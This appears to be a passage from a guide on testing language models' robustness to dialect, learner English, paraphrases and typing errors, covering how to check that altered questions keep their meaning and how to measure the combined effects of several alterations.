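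Speakers of a dialect remain the best source of variants in it. They know the spelling, they can leave a sentence without dialect features where that is natural, and they notice when a variant is a caricature. At two minutes a question, one person could rewrite 200 questions in under seven hours. The tester needs several speakers per dialect because each has their own habits. The tester should ask them what they would type to a chatbot, since a request to write "in dialect" invites exaggeration.

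### A test of 18 dialects

*Trans-EnV* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) combined rules with a model to convert six benchmarks into 18 dialects and 20 kinds of learner English. For each dialect, it used the features that eWAVE rates A, and GPT-4 wrote a guideline on when and how to apply each one. A second model worked through the features in random order, and a third rejected any change that altered the meaning.

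These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of the seven models on most of the benchmarks it took:

| Benchmark | Original | Average over dialects | Average over beginners' English |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (science) | 97.5% | 96.8% | 87.8% |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 81.0% | 79.4% | 73.5% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 96.1% | 94.0% | 76.7% |
| WinoGrande (filling a gap) | 91.1% | 79.4% | 44.6% |

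Dialect lowered this model's scores by one or two points on most benchmarks, and the other models' scores fell by similar amounts. Averaged over all seven models, the drop was about 2 points on GSM8K and 11 on WinoGrande, in which the model chooses between two people or things to fill a gap in a sentence. A small edit to such a sentence can change the right answer or leave the sentence without one, so WinoGrande is a poor measure of how well a model understands Welsh or Scottish users.

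The score drops for dialect are probably a little too small, because they include questions that didn't change. On ARC, 30% of the dialect questions were identical to the originals because no dialect feature fitted them. GPT-4o-mini lost 1.0 point on ARC overall, or about 1.4 points on the questions that did change. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a text, o4-mini scored 79.4% on the original questions and 86.0% on the dialect versions. Dialect is unlikely to make questions that much easier, so the results also contain some unexplained noise.

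How closely the text resembles real dialect is also uncertain. The people who judged the converted sentences had academic-level English and knew the list of features, but the paper does not describe them as speakers of the 18 dialects. One of the paper's examples is "There's 66 fishs in the fish tank." The rule made the plural regular, but a speaker who used that plural would surely spell it "fishes".

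*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) has a simpler design that testers could copy for African American English. It pairs 35 short texts in standard English with versions that keep the same content but add dialect features from a documented inventory. Nineteen models gave 144,402 responses about these texts. The paper's main statistical test compares the two versions of each text and treats the 35 pairs as the sample, which is right because running the same texts again adds no new wordings.

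### Second-language English

A learner's English depends on both their first language and their level. Turkish has no equivalent of "the", so Turkish speakers often leave it out. Beginners know fewer words and use simpler sentences than advanced learners, whatever their first language.

Lee and colleagues build learner variants from both factors, for ten first languages and two levels, basic and intermediate:

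1. The model replaces difficult words, using a list of 23,411 words with their levels. Up to 15% of the words may be above the learner's level, because some real learners' texts contain nearly that many.
2. It removes grammar that learners at that level have not yet mastered, based on a catalogue of 1,222 abilities.
3. It adds errors that are typical of the first language.

To find the typical errors, the team ran a grammar checker over learners' essays and kept the errors that had a statistically significant link to one first language, about ten for each language and level. They compared only learners at the same level, so that differences would reflect first language rather than skill.

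For a Turkish beginner, the ibuprofen question might become "What is biggest amount of ibuprofen I can take in one day?", which any doctor would understand. The generator's output can be much harder to understand. In one of the paper's examples, the opening of a maths problem changes from "Joe has twice as many cars as Robert" to "Joe has twice many car Robert".

A real learner might make each of these mistakes, but probably not all of them at once. The statistical test identifies errors that are more common in one group than in others, even if that group makes them infrequently. If Turkish speakers drop one preposition in ten and other learners drop one in thirty, the error passes the test, and the generator may then drop every preposition it can. The essays also differ from chatbot prompts. Someone worried about a dose can copy the drug's name from the box, use a translation app or ask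 in Turkish. For two of the three essay collections, GPT-4o-mini estimated the levels, and it was right 77% of the time on a separate test.

These problems make the large drops for learner English hard to interpret. On WinoGrande, every model's average was below 50%, the score expected from guessing between two options. On GSM8K, six of the seven models scored between 70.0% and 72.1% on the intermediate Turkish version, although they differ in ability and came from several companies. If the questions were intact but harder to read, the better models should have scored higher. Such similar scores suggest that roughly a quarter of the problems had become unanswerable. People who checked a sample also found that some accepted rewrites had lost their meaning.

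Lee and colleagues report higher scores for the English of French and Italian learners than for that of Arabic and Turkish learners, and attribute this partly to how much of each language was in the models' training data. The generator could also produce this pattern by damaging the questions, since it may change more in a Turkish learner's sentence than in an Italian's. By contrast, Schmidtová and colleagues found that simplified phrases in translation prompts did little harm. A tester would learn more about how a model serves Turkish users by collecting a few hundred questions from Turkish speakers than by generating thousands.

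### Three kinds of paraphrase

A paraphrase can change the words, the structure of the sentence, or both:

| Kind | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical | Some of the words | What is the highest amount of ibuprofen I can take in a day? |
| Syntactic | The structure, with nearly the same words | In a day, what is the maximum dose of ibuprofen that I can take? |
| Free | Anything except the request | How much ibuprofen can I take a day? |

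*When is Routing Meaningful?* (Huot, Kaisers and Lapata, 2026) places dialect, second-language English and paraphrases in the middle of a scale that runs from typing errors to rambling messages full of irrelevant detail. The paper studies routers, programs that decide which of several models should answer a prompt. Routers that look up the most similar earlier prompts often sent a reworded prompt to a different model, while routers that used a language model to choose were stable. When a product uses a router, testers should therefore record which model wrote each answer, because the router may be the reason an answer changed.

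Lexical and syntactic paraphrases are useful for finding the cause of a flip, since they change one thing at a time. For *The language of prompting*, Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2023) wrote 550 prompts by hand that differed in a single property, such as tense, active or passive voice, or one synonym. Replacing "may" with "might" lowered one model's accuracy at judging film reviews from 82% to 66%. Some of the prompts are odd ("Might you find this movie review positive?"), and the models date from 2022 and 2023, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about current models.

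Their more useful finding is that accuracy was unrelated to a prompt's length, how common its words were, or its perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts the text. Prompts with rare synonyms or complicated sentences often did better than plain ones, so testers can't find the difficult paraphrases just by looking for unusual ones.

### Finding the wordings people use

For an estimate of average accuracy in use, the tester needs common paraphrases more than difficult ones. A company with logs can look for different prompts that ask for the same thing:

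1. Search the logs for prompts that mention ibuprofen, including misspellings and brand names.
2. Have software group them by similarity of meaning.
3. Have people read each group and take out prompts with a different intent, such as "What is the minimum dose of ibuprofen?"
4. Correct typing errors, so that "maximim" doesn't count as a new wording, and count how often each wording occurs.

The software tends to miss wordings that are very different from the rest. "Is 6 Advil in 24 hours ok" is about the same limit as the base prompt but shares almost no words with it. Someone has to judge whether it belongs in the group, since the best answer begins with yes or no. A sample of the ibuprofen prompts that ended up in no group is therefore worth reading.

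The count also gives an estimate of the share of future prompts whose wording is not yet in the collection. If 300 of 1,000 prompts have a wording that occurs only once, that share is probably about 30%. This estimate goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, and it assumes that future prompts will resemble past ones.

A company without logs can ask people to phrase a need in their own words. It should describe a situation without using the wording it wants to test, because people copy what they have just read. For example, it could ask, "You have a bad headache and a box of ibuprofen, and you're worried about taking too many. What would you type?" Speakers of Scots and learners of English can do the same exercise to produce dialect and learner variants. However, people may write more carefully about an imaginary headache than a real one, and how often each phrasing appears is meaningful only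 if the participants resemble the users.

The easiest way to collect paraphrases is to ask a model for twenty ways to phrase the question. The list is useful for finding wordings the tester hadn't thought of, but it doesn't show how common each one is.

### Whether model-written paraphrases are too easy

Many testers worry that a model will paraphrase every question in tidy standard English, so that the paraphrases resemble each other and the text that models learned from. A test made of such paraphrases might be too easy.

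When Liu and colleagues instructed models to act as users, most of the models made fewer errors than real people, and all of them were wordier. This is good evidence that models write more neatly than real users. A model asked for paraphrases is therefore unlikely to write "ibuprofen max per day??" unless the tester asks for something like it.

The evidence that tidy wording makes a test easier is weaker. Leidinger and colleagues found that familiar wording gave no consistent advantage, but they tested only older models. Brittlebench's model-written paraphrases lowered GPT-5's score by 5.7 points. Such paraphrases can clearly cause failures, but the benchmark has no human-written ones for comparison.

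A simple way to compare human and model paraphrases is to have people and a model reword the same few hundred questions, have judges remove any version that changes the meaning, and compare the flip rates. The tester should run the human versions once with their typing errors and once with the errors corrected, because otherwise a difference might come from spelling rather than word choice.

### CombEval and studies with larger effects

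The best recent evidence on free rewording comes from counting problems. In *CombEval*, Zhou, Kuželka and colleagues (2026) generate each problem in a formal language, so that a solver program can compute the exact answer, and then turn it into English with fixed templates. The English is correct but stiff, as in "From set_0, we select 7 elements without replacement". To test whether the stiffness matters, they had Gemini 3 Flash rewrite the problems as brief stories. The problem quoted here became one about a coach picking 7 of 10 students for a debating competition.

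The same model then translated each story back into the formal language, and the team kept the story only if the solver got the original answer. This catches most changes of meaning, but a story about choosing 3 students from 10 instead of 7 could pass, because there are 120 ways to do either.

The results below are for 300 pairs of problems. The flip rate can be calculated from the other three columns by adding the two accuracies and subtracting twice the share of pairs where both answers are right.

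| Model | Template | Story | Both right | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80.4% | 79.6% | 72.5% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 82.3% | 80.3% | 74.2% | 14.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.4% | 89.3% | 84.3% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.6% | 94.6% | 91.8% | 3.5% |

No model's accuracy changed by more than 2 points, a difference that could be due to chance, but the two weakest models got a different result on about one problem in seven. Gemini 3 Flash did slightly better on the stories it had written, but GPT-5.5 also did better on those stories, so there is no sign that a model does especially well on its own wording.

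Zhou and colleagues conclude that the strongest models depend less on a particular wording. Their higher accuracy explains part of this. With accuracies of 92.6% and 94.6%, GPT-5.5 can flip on at most 13% of the pairs (the sum of its error rates, 7.4% and 5.4%), while a model that gets 80% right on both versions can flip on up to 40%. GPT-5.5 flipped on about a quarter of the maximum possible number of pairs, and DeepSeek-V3.2 on over a third of its own maximum. GPT-5.5 flipped on only about ten problems, too few to show that it is more consistent than its accuracy would suggest. The lower flip rate is still an improvement for users, whatever its cause.

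Bogavelli, Bamgbose and colleagues (2026) found much larger effects in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models in Enterprise Applications*. They tested 11 models on office tasks such as summarising support chats, and minor changes lowered performance by up to 40 points. That figure covers every kind of change they made, including translation and new output formats. Paraphrases belong to their mildest group, along with spelling, spacing, punctuation, capitals and tone. The average robustness score for that group was 85.5 out of 100.

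The score is 100 minus the percentage of answers whose content and quality both changed, so about 14.5% of the answers changed in quality, for better or worse. That is close to the flip rates of the weaker models in CombEval, but the measures aren't quite the same, because a model judged most of the answers here on several criteria, and a slight change on any of them counted. Some answers also change when the same prompt runs twice.

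Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, tested 12,000 instructions in 11 versions each and had a model score the answers from 1 to 100. Instructions with lower average scores also varied more in score between versions, and this relationship accounted for 70% of the differences in average score. Some of this relationship, which they call a scaling law, is arithmetic. If all 11 versions score 90, the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 0. If one version drops to 35, the average falls to 85 and the standard deviation rises to 16. The 11 versions also mix paraphrases with typing errors, irrelevant background and deliberate vagueness, and the vague ones may not keep the original meaning. The study therefore can't show how much paraphrasing alone matters.

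The difference between CombEval and the office tasks probably comes mostly from the type of answer. A counting problem has one right number, while a summary can lose a detail or gain a mistake whenever the prompt's wording changes. The ibuprofen question is somewhere in between, because the dose is either right or wrong, but warnings, such as one about stomach ulcers, may appear with one wording and not another. A tester should score the dose and the warnings separately.

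### Which ibuprofen variants a usage profile would favour

Without logs, the frequencies are guesses, but some differences are large enough to guess with confidence:

| Variant | Wording | Likely frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Free paraphrase | How much ibuprofen can I take a day? | High, probably above the base prompt |
| Lexical paraphrase | What is the highest amount of ibuprofen I can take in a day? | Low |
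| Syntactic paraphrase | In a day, what is the maximum dose of ibuprofen that I can take? | Very low |
| Learner English | What is biggest amount of ibuprofen I can take in one day? | Depends on the users |
| Scots | Whit's the maximum dose o ibuprofen I can tak in a day? | Low outside Scotland |

Most of the tests should go to the free paraphrase and to short forms such as "ibuprofen max dose per day", since 11% of the typed questions in the WhatsApp study were lists of keywords. The syntactic paraphrase is worth running only to find out why another variant failed. The Scots and learner variants need their own minimum number of tests, however rare they are. The wordings in the table are placeholders until Scots speakers and learners supply their own.

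## Checking that a variant still asks the same thing

A model may fail on a learner-style problem such as "Joe has twice many car Robert" because it understands learners' English poorly, or because the rewrite made the problem unanswerable. Accuracy drops in both cases, so a tester has to check the variants before attributing the drop to the model. *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence to Sequence Models* makes this point about machine translation, where researchers had largely ignored whether altering a sentence also changed its meaning.

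*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) measured how often such mistakes happen. It ran about 560,000 tests on three models, using 36 rules that each predict how an alteration should affect the answer. Three researchers read 967 of the reported failures and found that only 62% were real mistakes by the model. The most common cause of false alarms was a faulty alteration, such as a misspelling that turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into "What is the apitpul of Chile?" The researchers read equal numbers of failures from every combination of model, task and rule, so the share of real mistakes among all the failures could be higher or lower.

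Repeating a test doesn't expose a damaged question, because the damage is present on every run. When the team ran the failed tests nine more times, 46% of the false alarms from faulty alterations failed all ten times, compared with 21% of the real mistakes.

### Three criteria for sameness

Researchers ask whether a variant has the same overall meaning, whether it keeps all the key information, or whether it has the same correct answer. These criteria can give different verdicts:

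| Variant | Same overall meaning | Key information kept | Same correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the usual dose of ibuprofen I can take in a day? | Yes, to a lenient judge | No | No |
| What is the maximum dose of ibuprofen I can take? | Yes, to a lenient judge | No | Unclear |
| I'm terrified of an overdose. What is the maximum dose of ibuprofen I can take in a day? | No, to a strict judge | Yes | Yes |

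The variant with "usual" is still about how much ibuprofen to take in a day, so a judge who looks only at the overall meaning may accept it. But the right answer is now an ordinary dose instead of the upper limit, so a model that answers correctly will lose a point.

The frightened variant has the opposite problem. Faghih and colleagues tell their model judge to reject a paraphrase that adds or removes a constraint or changes the sentiment, and to check whether both questions make the same assumptions. The variant would fail this test because it adds fear, even though the maximum dose is the same.

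When measuring an accuracy drop, the tester scores the variant with the original answer key, so the correct answer has to stay the same. Two different questions can also share an answer. For example, there are as many ways to choose 3 students from 10 as there are to choose 7. A meaning-preserving variant, as defined here, must therefore also make the same request and include all the information needed to answer it. It helps to write down that information before anyone starts judging variants. For the ibuprofen question, it is the drug, the upper limit, the period of a day and the fact that the person is asking about themselves.

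### How to check a sample

1. Draw a random sample of variants for each perturbation. If several models write the paraphrases, draw a separate sample for each model.
2. Mix in some deliberately altered prompts as a control, such as the ibuprofen question with "minimum" in place of "maximum" or without "in a day".
3. Have two people compare each variant with its base prompt, independently and with the same written criteria.
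4. Have a third person settle the disagreements.
5. Give a model the same sample and criteria. If its verdicts match the people's closely enough, it can judge the variants that nobody has time to read.
6. Report the preservation rate (the share of variants that pass, leaving out the controls) together with the level of agreement.

The separate samples matter because models differ greatly in how often their paraphrases keep the original meaning. For *InfiniteScienceGym* (2026), a benchmark of questions about scientific data, researchers read 50 paraphrases from each of three models. GPT-OSS 20B kept the meaning in 96% of its paraphrases, Qwen3 4B in 78%, and Gemma 3 27B, the largest of the three, in only 62%. Between 94% and 100% of each model's paraphrases were fluent, so fluency doesn't show that a paraphrase has kept the meaning.

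The number of ratings grows quickly when judges check many details of each question. In *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026), judges assessed 12 properties of each question, including whether both paraphrases kept the intended answer. With two ratings per property, 690 questions required 16,560 ratings.

Simple agreement between judges can mislead when most variants are fine. Suppose two people each pass 90 of 100 variants and agree on 90 of them. If both had passed 90% at random, they would still have agreed on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. Cohen's kappa subtracts this chance agreement:

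kappa = (90 − 82) / (100 − 82) = 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A low value often means the criteria are vague. For example, they may leave unclear whether an added emotion counts as a change.

The altered prompts show how many changes a judge misses. If a judge passes every good variant, 40% of the altered prompts and 94% of the real sample, the true preservation rate is about 90%, since 90% + 0.4 × 10% = 94%. This correction assumes that the altered prompts are as hard to spot as the generator's own mistakes. Almost any judge would catch a prompt that asks about the weather instead of ibuprofen, so a control that obvious would make the judge look better than it is.

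Test results can also help identify variants to recheck. *CleanScore* (2026) argues that if a rewrite has lost necessary information, more than one model should fail on it, and if it gives away a hint, models should get right what they previously got wrong. But several models can also fail on an intact rewrite because they share weaknesses. Three rewrites that the paper examines closely had kept all their information, but their questions were short or gave few clues.

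### Edit distance and embedding similarity

Tran reports edit distance beside the judge's verdict because a generator that returned every question unchanged would have a perfect preservation rate but test nothing. Edit distance is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other, which Tran scales for text length. It can't measure meaning, since changing "maximum" to "minimum" takes two edits and a good paraphrase may take dozens. But when the judge passes a variant, a distance well above zero shows that the wording changed.

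Embedding similarity looks like a better measure of meaning. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar lists get a score close to 1. Tran found that this score tended to rise with the judge's verdict (a rank correlation of 0.57) and concluded that it added little to the verdict, while edit distance was more independent of it (−0.37). Both correlations are moderate, so they support this conclusion only modestly.

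A better reason to distrust the score is that it can stay high when a small change reverses the meaning. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) has an example in which negating a long sentence about research grants gave a similarity of 0.98, higher than the 0.96 for changing "may be available" to "may very well be available". According to *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025), such scores mostly reflect a text's topic. Romanou and colleagues cite an average similarity of 0.962 as evidence that Brittlebench's variants kept their meaning. They used a different embedding model, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but a high average can't rule out changes like "maximum" to "minimum".

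### Three audits with different results

Romanou and colleagues checked the four kinds of perturbation most likely to damage a question: typing errors, deleted short words, merged words and split words. GPT-5 judged 100 variants for each combination of perturbation and benchmark, 2,400 in all, and found only five that had lost crucial information. This could happen if, for example, a split in "greater than" changed the logic of a question or a missing "of" made a quantity ambiguous.

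In *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation*, Liu, Yang and colleagues at Harvard (2026) had people judge whether each variant's overall meaning and key information were intact. A variant passed if both were. The team took typing errors from MulTypo and learner-style rewrites from Trans-EnV. MulTypo's developers had asked people only whether the errors looked natural.

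Tran checked perturber, the IBM tool, which offers 68 perturbations in 11 families. A flag marks a perturbation as in scope if it is a natural change that a real user could make without changing the meaning. Eight are out of scope because they add hidden instructions or otherwise change the task, and the audit used such perturbations as controls. The flag is a design decision, so a tester still has to check the variants. For example, one in-scope perturbation replaces letters with identical-looking ones from another alphabet, which few people would do by accident.

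| Audit | Judge | Variants judged | Preservation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brittlebench | GPT-5, with people checking a smaller sample | 2,400 | 99.8% |
| Harvard, typing errors | Two people and a third for disagreements | 135 | 88%, 77% and 63% at 10, 40 and 70 errors per 100 words |
| Harvard, learner English | Two people and a third for disagreements | 360 | 60% to 73%, depending on the first language |
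| perturber | Llama 3.3 70B | 313, including controls | 67% in scope, 15% for controls |

Part of the gap between Brittlebench and perturber comes from their different criteria. Tran's judge compared meanings directly and often rejected variants that began with a persona or an emotional appeal. Brittlebench would accept these variants as long as the correct answer stayed the same. All of perturber's formatting and padding changes passed, as did 74% of its word-level changes.

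In the Harvard audit, the preservation rate fell by 25 points as errors became more frequent. But error frequency can't explain why Brittlebench's rate is so much higher, because its default gives every word a 50% chance of a typing error. Even if all five damaged variants were among the 600 with typing errors, more than 99% of those 600 would have passed, compared with 77% of the Harvard variants at 40 errors per 100 words.

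The judge is a more likely explanation, because GPT-5 may be able to read badly damaged text that people can't. Some models translated correctly from instructions that people found illegible. In Brittlebench's human check, three experts judged 35 variants per combination and agreed with GPT-5 in 94% of cases. Since GPT-5 rejected almost nothing, most of the other 6% must be variants that people rejected, which would put the human preservation rate lower, at about 94%.

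Even that figure is uncertain. The experts agreed with one another 89% of the time, with a kappa of 0.71. That combination normally occurs only if each expert rejects about a quarter of the variants, but experts who rejected that many couldn't have agreed with GPT-5 so often. Perhaps the figures come from different mixes of questions.

A model judge can also be too strict. When perturber swaps in identical-looking letters, a person sees the same question, but the judge receives different tokens and may fail to recognise the words. It then rejects the variant because of the same weakness that the test is meant to measure. At other times, Llama 3.3 70B was too lenient. It passed a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that begins "Why did the capital of France", which is very unlikely to have the same answer.

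Small samples limit all these comparisons. Liu and colleagues used 45 base prompts, so each of their rates for typing errors has a margin of error of 10 to 15 points. They also checked 288 prompts that combined learner English with typing errors, and 92% of those with the fewest errors passed, a higher rate than for learner English alone. Adding errors can't repair a question, so the rate is probably higher because the combined check used only 12 base prompts and these were easier to preserve. Tran's audit used six short texts, so its 67% is a poor guide to how perturber would affect a tester's own questions.

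The low rates for learner English contrast with Lee and colleagues' own check of Trans-EnV, in which three people judged 25 outputs from the model that wrote the variants and found 23 valid. However, the generator makes several changes in a row, about 2.5 per learner-style question on ARC, and people found that only 83.6% of the changes its checking model accepted had kept the meaning. If each change independently has an 83.6% chance of keeping the meaning, about 64% of the questions (0.836^2.5) would still ask the same thing. That is within the Harvard range, although the Harvard team's six benchmarks did not include ARC.

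### How damaged variants inflate the drop

Suppose a model answers 90% of the base prompts correctly and the perturbation doesn't affect it. If 20% of the variants are unanswerable and the scorer marks all of them wrong, accuracy on the variants is 0.8 × 90% = 72%, an apparent drop of 18 points caused entirely by the unanswerable variants.

In general, if v is the preservation rate and the damaged questions were originally as easy as the others,

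measured drop = v × drop on valid variants + (1 − v) × (base accuracy − accuracy on damaged variants)

The inflation is smaller when the model gets some damaged questions right:

| Accuracy on damaged variants | Apparent drop for an unaffected model |
|---|---|
| 0% | 18 points |
| 25%, as from guessing among four options | 13 points |
| 60% | 6 points |

The formula can also be used to calculate the drop on valid variants from the measured drop. If the measured drop is 25 points and the model gets every damaged variant wrong, the drop on valid variants is (25 − 18) / 0.8 = 8.75 points.

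The accuracy of this correction depends on how accurately the preservation rate is estimated. With 50 judged variants, a rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 11 points, so the inflation could be from 8 to 28 points. With 200 judged variants, the range narrows to between 13 and 23 points.

Some variants that the judges reject can still be answered. In the Harvard study, GPT-5.2 solved 91% of the maths problems with 70 errors per 100 words, although the judges had passed only 63% of the variants across all six benchmarks at that rate. Assuming zero accuracy on the rejected variants would therefore overcorrect for them. When people have judged the individual variants, the tester can avoid this assumption by calculating the accuracy drop on the valid variants alone, comparing them only with their own base prompts.

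### Whether to discard damaged variants

Researchers who want to isolate the effect of wording usually discard variants that no longer ask the same thing. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) used models to rewrite test questions in the styles of different people. For each benchmark, the researchers read 60 of the rewrites with the largest changes in performance, then used a model to check whether the rewritten text still supported the correct answers. They made the check strict, accepting that it would discard some good rewrites, and they describe the remaining drop in performance as a lower bound on the effect of style.

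Treating the performance drop measured after strict filtering as a lower bound is reasonable if the discarded good rewrites were harder than those that remained, which is likely when the check rejects unusual wording. But the bound isn't guaranteed, because any damaged question that passes the check increases the measured drop. Strict filtering can also hide differences between groups of users. If it removes more variants written in one learner style than in another, the two groups may look more alike than they are.

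The argument for keeping damaged variants is that people do send garbled prompts. Suppose someone asks, "What is the maximum dose of quindine I can take in a day?" The word is one typing error away from both quinine and quinidine, so a pharmacist couldn't know which drug the person means, and the best response is to ask. A scorer who uses the answer key for quinine would mark that response wrong and might give full credit to a lucky guess.

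Such prompts need their own scoring rules. Asking which drug the person means should count as correct, and giving a dose for one drug without mentioning the ambiguity should count as wrong. But asking what "maximim" means is unhelpful, so the tester should also record how often the model asks for clarification when the question is clear.

This is worth testing because models often guess. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models can recognise an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, but rarely ask for clarification when answering it. They ask even less often when the prompt includes retrieved documents. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes earlier research in which models using software tools tended to invent missing details instead of asking for them.

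A tester can keep the damaged variants in a separate set and leave them out when calculating the accuracy drop. To estimate how much these variants matter in real use, the tester should use the logs to find how often people send unclear prompts and weight the results by that frequency.

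## Testing perturbations in combination

The question "whit's the maximim dose o ibuprofen i can tak in a day" contains dialect, a typing error and missing capitals. A test that applies one perturbation at a time covers each of these changes separately but never all three in the same prompt.

The number of possible combinations grows quickly with each added perturbation. Perturber has 68 perturbations, and a tester combines them by feeding the output of one into the next. There are 68 choices for the first perturbation and 67 for the second, which makes 4,556 ordered pairs. Adding a third perturbation makes 300,696 ordered triples. At a tenth of a cent per answer, running every pair on 1,000 questions would cost about $4,600, and running every triple about $300,000.

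The order of perturbations matters because each one changes the output of the previous one. In Tran's example, capitalising each word of "hello world" and then merging the words gives "HelloWorld", but merging first gives "Helloworld". Similarly, a model that paraphrases a question after someone has added a typo will probably correct the typo.

Most orders are unrealistic, though. A person chooses words in their own dialect and then types them, after which software may reformat the text. If the tester always applies perturbations in that order, 2,278 pairs and 50,116 triples remain.

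### What an interaction measures

If two perturbations each lower accuracy, the simplest guess is that together they lower it by the sum of the two drops. The *interaction* is the difference between that guess and the result:

interaction = drop from the first + drop from the second − drop from both together

A positive interaction means that the combination does less damage than the sum, and a negative one means that it does more.

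Suppose a model answers ten questions correctly. A typing error makes it fail on questions 1 and 2, and dialect makes it fail on questions 2, 3 and 4. If nothing else goes wrong, the combination makes it fail on questions 1 to 4. The separate drops add up to 50 points but the combined drop is 40, so the interaction is +10, because both separate drops include question 2 and the combined drop counts it once. Now suppose the model also answers question 5 correctly under each change alone but fails on it under both. The combined drop becomes 50 points and the interaction is zero, even though the combination has caused a new failure. A tester should therefore also count the questions that the model fails only under the combination.

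### The Harvard study of typing errors and learner English

The Harvard study by Liu and colleagues is the most direct test of such a combination. It covers GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B on six benchmarks. Each question appears in four conditions: the original, a learner-style rewrite, the original with typing errors, and the rewrite with typing errors. The rewrites imitate beginners from eight first-language backgrounds, and the typing errors are added at rates of 10, 40 or 70 per 100 words. This gives 36 scores for each model on each benchmark, or 864 in all.

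Here are GPT-5.2's scores on GSM8K for one of the eight languages and the highest error rate:

| | No typing errors | 70 errors per 100 words |
|---|---|---|
| Original English | 96.8% | 91.0% |
| Rewrite based on Arabic speakers' English | 71.7% | 64.6% |

The rewrite alone lowers the score by 25.1 points and the typing errors alone lower it by 5.8, which adds up to 30.9. Together they lower it by 32.2 points, so the interaction is 30.9 − 32.2 = −1.3 points. The same rate of typing errors therefore lowers the score by 5.8 points on the original questions and by 7.1 on the rewritten ones.

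That difference is too small to mean much by itself. If the team used all 1,319 problems in the GSM8K test set, 1.3 points is about 17 problems. If typing errors change the result on 10% of the problems in each row, the interaction's margin of error is about 2.4 points. Seven of GPT-5.2's eight interactions at this error rate are negative, which hints at a real effect, but the eight aren't independent because they all use the same two scores for original English.

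These are the average interactions over all models, languages and error rates:

| Benchmark | What the model does | Average interaction |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Answers multiple-choice knowledge questions | +3.2 points |
| HellaSwag | Picks the most sensible continuation | +0.9 |
| GSM8K | Solves school maths problems | +0.1 |
| IFEval | Follows instructions that a program can check | +1.0 |
| AlpacaFarm | Writes answers that compete with a reference answer | −1.8 |
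| MT-Bench | Holds a short conversation, scored from 0 to 5 | −0.03 on that scale |

The MMLU figure comes almost entirely from Llama, whose average interaction on MMLU is +11.2 points. The other three models average about +0.6. A floor effect could explain Llama's result, since guessing gets about 25% of questions right. If each perturbation alone brings accuracy close to that level, combining them has little room to lower it further.

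On GSM8K, the 96 interactions that can be calculated from the published accuracies range from −3.1 to +4.0 points, with a standard deviation of about 1.5. The paper reports a standard deviation of 5.7 points, which is inconsistent with its accuracy figures. For the five benchmarks with a published overall spread, the spread is larger than the average, so the sign of the average is a poor guide to the result for a particular model or language.

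The conversation scores are the least reliable. In a check of 24 answers per condition, MT-Bench's model judge scored answers to clean prompts 0.37 points higher than people did, and answers to mistyped prompts 0.32 points lower. Both differences are larger than any model's average interaction on MT-Bench, which was at most 0.15. Many of the learner-style rewrites had also lost their meaning, and adding typos to a question that is already unanswerable can't lower the score much, which would make some interactions look more positive than they are.

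Adding the separate drops is a reasonable start for a tester who needs a rough estimate of average accuracy. This method would have come within about 4 points in every GSM8K case, but it would have been badly wrong for Llama on MMLU, so a few combinations still need to be tested directly.

### Adding drops or multiplying them

*TestifAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026), a method for testing combinations, uses a multiplicative baseline instead of an additive one. If a model gets 90% right under one perturbation and 80% under another, and the two act independently, multiplying the accuracies gives an expected 72% under both.

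Multiplying the raw accuracies counts the model's ordinary mistakes twice, so a better estimate multiplies the shares of the original score that each perturbation leaves. In the Harvard data, Llama scores 76.9% on the original GSM8K problems and 58.1% with heavy typing errors, so the typing errors leave 75.6% of its score. The French-based rewrite alone lowers the score to 65.5%, and 75.6% of that gives an expected score of 49.5% with both perturbations. The actual score is 47.7%, 1.8 points worse than expected. Adding the two drops instead gives an expected score of 46.7%, so the interaction becomes +1.0, slightly better than expected.

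Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things. Points are easier to convert into a number of wrong answers, and this section reports interactions in points. Testers who report that two perturbations "reinforce each other" should say which baseline they used, especially when the interaction is small.

### Covering arrays

Software testers have long faced more combinations of settings than they can test. They call each thing that varies, such as spelling, a factor, and each of its settings a level. Their usual tool is a *covering array*, a set of tests in which every pair of levels from different factors appears together at least once.

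Four factors with three levels each have 3⁴ = 81 combinations. Nine tests are enough to cover all the pairs, as Ahmed, Gambardella and Zamli (2019) note in *A New Approach to Speed up Combinatorial Search Strategies*. Here is such an array for the ibuprofen question:

| Test | Spelling | Dialect | Wording | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | Standard | Original | Normal |
| 2 | Correct | Scots | Paraphrase | Quotation marks |
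| 3 | Correct | Learner | Polite request | Lower case |
| 4 | Typing error | Standard | Paraphrase | Lower case |
| 5 | Typing error | Scots | Polite request | Normal |
| 6 | Typing error | Learner | Original | Quotation marks |
| 7 | Drug misspelt | Standard | Polite request | Quotation marks |
| 8 | Drug misspelt | Scots | Original | Lower case |
| 9 | Drug misspelt | Learner | Paraphrase | Normal |

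Test 8 could be "whit's the maximum dose o ibuprofin i can tak in a day?" Any two columns of the array, such as spelling and layout, contain all nine pairs of their levels exactly once. No smaller array would work, because two factors with three levels already have nine pairs. The array covers only 36 of the 108 possible triples, so it can miss a failure that occurs only when three particular settings are combined.

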